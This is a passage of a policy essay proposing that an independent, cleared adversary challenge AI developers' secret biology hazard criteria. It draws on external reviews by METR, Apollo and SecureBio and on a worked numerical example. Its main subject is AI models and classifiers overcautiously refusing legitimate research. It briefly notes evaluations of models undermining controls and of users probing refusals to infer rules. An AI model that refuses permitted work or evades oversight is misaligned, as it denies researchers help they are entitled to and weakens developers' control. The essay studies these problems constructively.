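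It has some useful protections. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, and it will disclose which requests for access the company refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the complete, unredacted report. That committee can press the company over findings the public cannot read, though the committee belongs to the organization under review.

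Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will work at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

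METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and plans to test its monitoring. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise of "employee level" access, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The criticism is fair, but more access would not by itself help a scientist whose question a model refused to answer. OpenAI said the first assessments would concentrate on models during training and internal use, but the scientist's complaint is about a publicly released model.

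Both companies also choose their reviewers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that one idea discussed was having company employees watch the evaluators work. A person familiar with earlier reviews told Reuters that risk information can overlap with trade secrets, which leads to arguments about redaction. Without a law or an agreed standard, a reviewer who dislikes the terms can refuse the job, but the company can then ask someone else.

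### Reviews of unredacted reports

Anthropic has also let outsiders read private versions of its risk reports. The review that comes closest to covering hazard criteria is by SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, which examined the chemical and biological part of the February 2026 report. 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of further material. Anthropic answered more than 70 of SecureBio's questions over two months. It could have blocked or redacted the review, which SecureBio published in July. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible for known weapons, and low but quite uncertain for new ones.

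SecureBio also has its own hazard criteria. It withholds dangerous material from its reports if the material belongs to what it calls the BioTIER refusal set, or after consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. Developers may identify confidential business information for redaction but may not use redaction to hide poor results. So an organization outside the AI companies can apply criteria for dangerous biology and consult others about doubtful cases. But SecureBio uses these criteria to decide what to withhold from its own reports, and it assesses whether models are dangerous and whether their safeguards work.

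METR has reviewed other parts of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public text. This is good evidence that a reviewer can do more than approve what it reads. But according to METR's updated review, it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence. In October, METR recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information the company had redacted from the August report, 春夏冬 notes. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review as well, but did neither.

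Google has had less of this kind of review. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot examined whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions, so it did not test what Google's models refuse to tell biologists.

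| Review | Who chose the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Who controls redaction | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | Most internal tools and systems, but not customer data or model design | Anthropic, within agreed categories | Risks, incidents and weak safeguards |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | Gaps in tests for deception and similar behaviour |
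| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request it, but not to hide bad findings | Models that undermine controls |
| SecureBio on Anthropic's February 2026 report | Anthropic | Unredacted report and further material | Anthropic | Underestimated chemical and biological risk |

No published description of these jobs includes arguing that a hazard criterion is too broad. A reviewer might mention such a criterion, but can complete a report on catastrophic risk without asking whether the vaccine researcher should have received an answer. These reviewers mostly test whether a company has been too lax. An amicus who argues for privacy in the FISA court tests whether the government wants too much power, so the closest equivalent at an AI company would be someone who tests whether it withholds too much.

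### Evidence of wrongful refusals

The focus on weak safeguards has exposed real problems. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that from May 2025 to April 2026 its blocking classifiers had not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company could count these exchanges because it only had to know whether the classifiers were running. To count wrongful refusals, somebody would have to reread refused requests and decide which ones deserved an answer.

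The evidence from scientists is much more limited. Some have complained online that models refused routine biology questions or stopped helping with ordinary research software. These complaints are hard to assess because readers often see only part of the conversation and may not be able to tell whether the model or a classifier caused the refusal. The complaints are good evidence that the problem exists, but they cannot show how common it is, because scientists who go elsewhere without complaining are not counted.

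Developers' own figures are more systematic, but they can hide the effect on the people refused most often. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that an early version of its classifiers had refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version raised refusals in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But most people do not ask about virology. If 2 per cent of conversations were about sensitive science and all the extra refusals fell on them, the classifiers would block 19 per cent of those conversations. That assumption is extreme, but an average for all users cannot rule it out. A separate refusal rate for biologists could test it, and developers could publish that rate without revealing the classifiers' criteria.

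Developers accept that excessive caution has drawbacks. Anthropic wrote in its account of the nuclear classifier that an overcautious system might refuse legitimate engineering coursework. Their main remedy has been to make exceptions for people they trust. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to give trusted users a version of a model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI offered vetted life-science and biodefence customers a less restricted version of GPT-5 that would discuss sensitive research in detail but still refuse to help with weapons.

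This is a sensible answer to the problem of purpose, because a company can check an institution's identity and work more reliably than a model can judge a stranger's question. It should help the vaccine researcher if she works at a large institute that has time to apply. A student or a scientist at a small laboratory may not qualify, and would still be subject to the original criterion. Exceptions can also make it harder to notice that a rule is too broad, since the experts best able to explain the problem are the first to be exempted.

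## Designing a cleared adversary for AI hazard criteria

The outsiders who now get access to Anthropic and OpenAI mostly look for safeguards that are too weak. A cleared adversary would instead read the confidential hazard criteria and argue that a particular one blocks too much legitimate research. Most of these criteria are company secrets rather than government secrets, so clearance would usually mean a background check and a confidentiality agreement.

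The idea is largely untried. There are proposals for courts inside AI companies and for boards to watch the government's use of AI, but apparently none for a FISA-style amicus who argues against a developer's secret rules.

### The nearest proposals

*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) is the closest proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their models should behave, but these leave many hard cases open. Darmon and Reed want each developer to set up an in-house court to interpret its document. A user who thought a model had wrongly refused a request would press a button and explain why in a few sentences. An AI system would sort the complaints, and five to seven full-time employees would pick the cases that raised new questions. They would invite briefs from the public and publish reasoned opinions, which the developer would use to train its models.

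This would work less well for hazard criteria. Members of the public can write a useful brief about a published rule, but they would have to guess at what a secret one says. Darmon and Reed also want the judges to investigate cases themselves, because they think hearing two opposing sides would be too burdensome. That is reasonable when anyone can send in an objection. But if the rule is secret, the judges would hear mainly from their own colleagues, much as the FISA court heard only from the government.

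Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) that technology companies, U.S. states and foreign allies can provide some of the checks on secret government action that people usually expect from congressional committees, courts and whistleblowers. The government needs their help, so it has to show them some of its secrets and persuade them to cooperate. For example, a company defending a network against foreign hackers can question the government's evidence about who the hackers are without disclosing it.

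Deeks's surrogates have leverage because the government needs their cooperation. A developer doesn't need anyone's cooperation to refuse a virologist's question, so a contract or a law would have to give some power to the cleared adversary who argues on her behalf.

Deeks also uses law professor David Pozen's distinction between deep and shallow secrets. A secret is deep when a small group of similar officials hides even its existence, so nobody else knows to ask about it. The 2006 reading of Section 215 was close to a deep secret. Hazard criteria are shallower because everyone knows they exist, and showing them to one person with a different background would make them shallower still without making them public.

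Deeks's later book, *The Double Black Box*, is about military and intelligence agencies that use AI. In her summary of it, Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she warns that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink, which outsiders with other aims help to counter. According to Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, the book suggests an expert board, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposes the same model. Such a board could investigate an agency's AI and report on it, but it would not argue one side and would have no authority over a private company's refusals.

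### Who appoints and pays

Developers now choose their own reviewers and sometimes pay them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but it also said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

A government agency could appoint the adversary, but the agency might not be independent either. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026, describes staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, nominally an independent division, informally reporting to a White House office. The government also has its own undisclosed AI framework. A June executive order directed a group led by the NSA to work out how developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release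 (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). By September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right were asking the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

An industry body would probably be the most practical choice. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body to test models before release. The talks followed a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms fund and a federal agency supervises. A similar body could charge every developer a fee, keep a panel of adversaries and assign one to each case. The developer could object to a specific conflict of interest but could not pick someone else.

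Developers would need a reason to join. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government-authorized private bodies certify developers who opt in, and that certified developers get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Accepting an adversary could be a condition of certification. But a developer with that protection would have less to lose from a dangerous answer while the adversary pressed it to block less. A law that required the review without offering that protection would avoid this problem. A bill on independent evaluation, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

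*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends rules that would also suit a panel of adversaries. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. The panel should include working biologists as well as security experts.

### Which changes trigger a review

The FISA rule on appointing amici depends on a judge noticing that a question is "novel or significant". A developer can use a measurement instead. Each time it planned to change a classifier, the developer would first run the new version on a fixed set of harmless biology requests. A review would start automatically if the new version blocked at least a tenth more of them than the last version an adversary had examined.

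Comparing each version with the last reviewed one stops a developer from avoiding review by tightening its criteria in small steps. If the reviewed version blocked 100 of the test requests and later ones blocked 105, 109 and 114, the third change would trigger a review because the total increase exceeded a tenth, even though no single step came near that. The test would also catch unwritten changes, since a retrained model can refuse more questions under the same written criteria.

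The adversary should write some of the test requests and keep them from the developer, who could otherwise adjust the classifier to pass. Any new written criterion should trigger a review, and so should a cluster of complaints from researchers in the same field. The adversary should also examine one or two old criteria of its choice each year, because the FISA amici did worst against practices the court had been approving for years.

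A new classifier rule could take effect at once and go to review afterwards, so that a newly discovered danger would not stay unblocked during the review. Review should come before documents are removed from training data, because the developer would have to retrain the model to undo a mistake.

### What the adversary sees

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the information a reviewer might need into four categories: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Roughly, these cover who is responsible, what the rules say, how staff apply them and how the model works. Technical access carries the greatest security risk, but a reviewer with too little access can judge only what a policy is meant to do, not whether it works.

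An adversary challenging one criterion needs its full text, the examples staff used to train and test the classifier on it, and the classifier's scores. The adversary does not need a copy of the model, because the developer's engineers could switch the criterion off and rerun the tests on the company's own machines while the adversary watches.

The adversary also needs a sample of refused requests, with names and other identifying details removed. METR's team at Anthropic does not normally see such requests.

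The body that appoints the adversary should keep the adversary's notes, so that a developer cannot remove them. British officials emptied a special advocate's safe partly because the government controlled her papers and computer. The adversary should also be free to raise problems nobody asked about, as FISA amici were before 2024.

### How refused researchers take part

Suppose the vaccine researcher asks why some strains of a virus escape antibodies, and the model refuses. She presses a button like the one Darmon and Reed describe, explains her work and agrees to let the adversary read the conversation. She already knows about the refusal, so the adversary can contact her without revealing anything.

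Once the adversary has read the criteria, her questions to a complainant can reveal what they contain. If she asks whether the complainant needs the names of particular mutations, the complainant can guess that the rule concerns mutations. One answer is to send every complainant in a field the same questionnaire, written before the adversary sees the criteria. For further questions, the Canadian approach seems best, in which a neutral person approves each one unless the developer shows a real risk.

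She should also get a gist, such as "The system treated your question as a request to design a strain, not to explain one." She could then reply that she was analysing samples from patients. She would learn nothing from "Your request was unsafe", and disclosing the full criterion might help an attacker.

An attacker could use the same button to find out why a request had failed, so only people whose identity and work have been checked should receive gists. That check should be open to students and small laboratories. Complaints from everyone else could still count towards a review. Darmon and Reed suggest hearing an issue only after a minimum number of users have raised it. But a fixed minimum would favour common complaints over those from a small field, even though 30 complaints from virologists may matter more than 3,000 from the general public.

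Some researchers will get a vague answer instead of a refusal and so will never complain. The adversary would have to find these vague answers by testing the model on questions whose answers biologists already know.

### Who decides, and how soon

Darmon and Reed would leave decisions to the developer's employees, who understand the models and can change them. They blame the failures of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on the company's social networks, partly on its position outside the company. The board had part-time members, issued fewer than 250 decisions in five years and, in their account, could only make recommendations that Meta was free to reject. (Meta did agree to follow its rulings on individual posts.)

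The low number of cases matters less here, because one ruling on a hazard criterion can affect thousands of requests. A part-time panel of three could handle the work. The appointing body would choose a biosecurity specialist, a working biologist and a chair used to weighing evidence, such as a retired judge.

Their ruling should stand unless the developer's board of directors overrides it in writing. Outsiders should not be able to force a company to give an answer it believes could help cause an epidemic. But the directors would have to sign the refusal, and the developer would have to publish how often they did so.

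The panel should write down its reasons even when few people will read them. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2019), Deeks notes that giving reasons in public can improve decisions and deter abuse, and argues that giving reasons also restrains officials whose work is classified.

A reasonable timetable would give the adversary 30 days to file a brief, the developer ten days to answer and the panel until day 60 to rule. SecureBio spent two months questioning Anthropic about one risk report, but a dispute over a single criterion is much narrower. The clock should start when the developer makes the change, unlike the 180-day limit on reviewing FISA opinions for release.

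### What the public learns

The developer should publish a short notice after each ruling, and the adversary should be able to dispute its wording before the panel. Once a year, the developer should also publish the number of reviews, rulings and overrides, and the rate at which it wrongly blocks biologists. Patel points out that the government has released parts of FISA court opinions about programmes it had long hidden, which suggests that agencies could say more about their AI than people assume, and companies probably could too.

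METR's work offers a model for handling the rest. METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. In its November assessment of Anthropic's research, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

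A reviewer can also disagree in public without revealing the evidence. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low but thought the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A cleared adversary who loses should have the same right to disagree publicly.

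### An invented case

In an invented example, a developer receives 2,000,000 biology requests in three months. Of these, 200 are hazardous, and the developer's classifier blocks 190 of them. It also blocks 19,998 of the 1,999,800 harmless requests, or 1 per cent. Because harmless requests are so much more common, only about one blocked request in 106 is hazardous.

One criterion covers any question about how a virus escapes antibodies. It is the only part of the classifier that would have stopped 12,000 of the wrongly blocked requests and 10 of the correctly blocked ones. The vaccine researcher and several colleagues complain, and the appointing body assigns an adversary.

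The adversary's brief asks the panel to drop the criterion:

> This criterion blocks 1,200 harmless requests for every hazardous one, while the rest of the classifier blocks about 44. Dropping the criterion would cut wrongful blocks from 19,998 to 7,998, and the classifier would still catch 180 of the 200 hazardous requests. The people the criterion stops are mostly studying vaccines, and textbooks already answer many of their questions.

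The developer's brief defends it:

> Without this criterion, the catch rate falls from 95 to 90 per cent, and 20 hazardous requests get through instead of 10. A wrongful block usually delays a researcher's work, while one of those ten extra answers could contribute to an epidemic. Past traffic also understates the danger, because attackers who found the gap would send more requests through it.

Both briefs are accurate, and the choice depends on how much worse a dangerous answer is than a wrongful block. Suppose a wrongful block wastes $50 of a researcher's time. The criterion then costs $600,000, or $60,000 for each hazardous request it stops. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the criterion is worth keeping when the chance that answering one such request leads to an epidemic exceeds about 1 in 17 million. Nobody can reliably estimate so small a chance, and the calculation leaves out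 any delay to a vaccine that might have prevented an epidemic.

The adversary therefore proposes a fallback in which the classifier would keep the criterion but send every request it flags to a slower, more careful model. In a trial on the 12,010 disputed requests, the slower model clears 10,800 of the harmless ones and blocks nine of the ten hazardous ones.

| Option | Harmless requests blocked | Hazardous requests blocked | Catch rate |
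|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the criterion | 19,998 | 190 | 95% |
| Drop it | 7,998 | 180 | 90% |
| Add a second check | 9,198 | 189 | 94.5% |

The panel chooses the second check, which removes most of the wrongful blocks and lets only one more hazardous request through. The developer publishes this notice:

> An independent adversary challenged one of the rules we use to decide when our models should withhold biological information. A review panel found that the rule blocked too much legitimate research, and we have changed how we apply it. In tests, wrongful blocks of biology requests fell by about half, with little change in our ability to stop hazardous ones. The adversary had asked for a larger change. We are keeping the rule confidential.

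The notice does not mention viruses or antibodies. An attacker could still compare the model's answers before and after the change, so the developer should wait and announce several changes together. The vaccine researcher can ask her question again in the meantime.

### Where the analogy fails

When amici were added to the FISA court, it already had judges whom the government could not dismiss and a statute that both sides could quote. A developer has neither. The outside panel partly replaces the judges, but without a statute, the company could answer the adversary's objection that a criterion was too broad by saying that its own rules allowed it. The developer should therefore first publish a general standard, such as blocking an answer only if it would give meaningful help, beyond what is easy to find, to someone trying to cause mass casualties. The adversary could then argue that a criterion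 went further than the standard.

A company also has no duty of candour. Government lawyers who mislead the FISA court can face professional discipline, but a developer that left an embarrassing test out of its reply might face no penalty. The contract should require the developer to disclose evidence against the criterion and set a penalty for hiding it. Judge Bates's worry about agencies becoming guarded would still apply, since staff might stop writing down their doubts if an adversary could read them.

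The government nearly always wants the surveillance it asks for, but an AI developer might welcome an excuse to refuse fewer requests, because refusals annoy customers. The developer could defend a useful criterion badly and then blame the panel for dropping it. To prevent this, the panel should be able to ask for a brief from a biosecurity organization such as SecureBio.

In other ways the adversary would be better off than an amicus. Article III does not apply to a private agreement, so the adversary could have a right to appeal without having suffered an injury. More importantly, the adversary can test a criterion, because an engineer can switch it off and count what changes. Judge Howard could not have determined by experiment what "relevant" meant in Section 215.

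However, the count is only as accurate as the labels. If staff use the disputed criterion to decide which requests are hazardous, they will find that it is nearly always right. Outside biologists should label a sample without knowing what the classifier did with it. Missed hazardous requests are even harder to count. In the invented case, about 1,980,000 requests got through and ten of them were hazardous, so someone who reread 10,000 at random would almost certainly find none. A real developer would have to estimate the classifier's catch rate from test requests, which may not resemble what attackers send.

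### Leaks, experts and capture

Developers would object first that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Deeks accepts this about her own surrogates, though she knew of no high-profile leaks by them. METR limits the risk by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and that they use a codename for it. Even so, in 2026 attackers stole a digital key that METR used for public models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

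Even if a developer rewrites a leaked criterion, attackers who saw it will still know which techniques it singled out. The cleared adversary should therefore see the most specific examples only for the criterion in dispute, and only on the company's machines. With those limits, the added risk seems small compared with the risk from the developer's own staff, who already work with the material every day.

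Qualified people are also scarce. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups that "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". Money may help, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But the adversary's job needs someone who understands both virology and classifiers, or two people who can work together. Reuters reported that companies were considering a ban on evaluators working inside two companies at once. That would waste scarce experts, and an adversary who had seen only one company's criteria could not notice that several had copied the same mistake.

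The few who qualify may grow too close to the developers. METR wrote that its need for good relations with developers affected a pilot review, in which it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An adversary would face more of this pressure because its job is to disagree. Assigning cases in rotation and paying adversaries from a common fund would help, because a developer could not punish an adversary by withholding the next job.

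Other people may distrust the adversary for different reasons. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI catastrophe as a leading concern. A virologist who wants her own questions answered has an obvious interest too. That is less of a problem in an adversary than in a judge, as long as she discloses it.

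### Delay, false reassurance and guessing the rules

Delay is a weaker objection than it was for the FISA court, because a new classifier rule would apply during the review. The researcher bears most of the delay, and without a review she might wait indefinitely. Changes to training data are the exception, because a 60-day review could hold up a model worth a great deal of money. Developers would be tempted to call such changes minor, so the measured trigger should cover them too, using a small trial model.

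False reassurance is a more serious risk. A company could tell every refused researcher that an independent adversary had examined its criteria, when the adversary had examined only three of them and lost twice. The annual figures should therefore include the number of criteria nobody has reviewed. Even then, some readers will assume the refusals are right because a review exists. A developer that never changed anything in response to the reviews would be using the adversary mainly for publicity.

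Users may also be able to work out the rules without help. Someone who sends hundreds of slightly different questions and notes which ones are refused will gradually learn where the limits are, and researchers who compare refusals can do the same by accident. Developers can make this harder by monitoring for repeated probing and closing the accounts responsible, but those measures may also catch a frustrated scientist who keeps rewording an honest question.

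This objection counts against secrecy more than against the adversary. The appointing body could test it by giving a few biologists an ordinary account and a month to reconstruct a criterion from refusals alone. If they came close, a determined attacker could too, and the adversary would have a strong argument for publishing the criterion.
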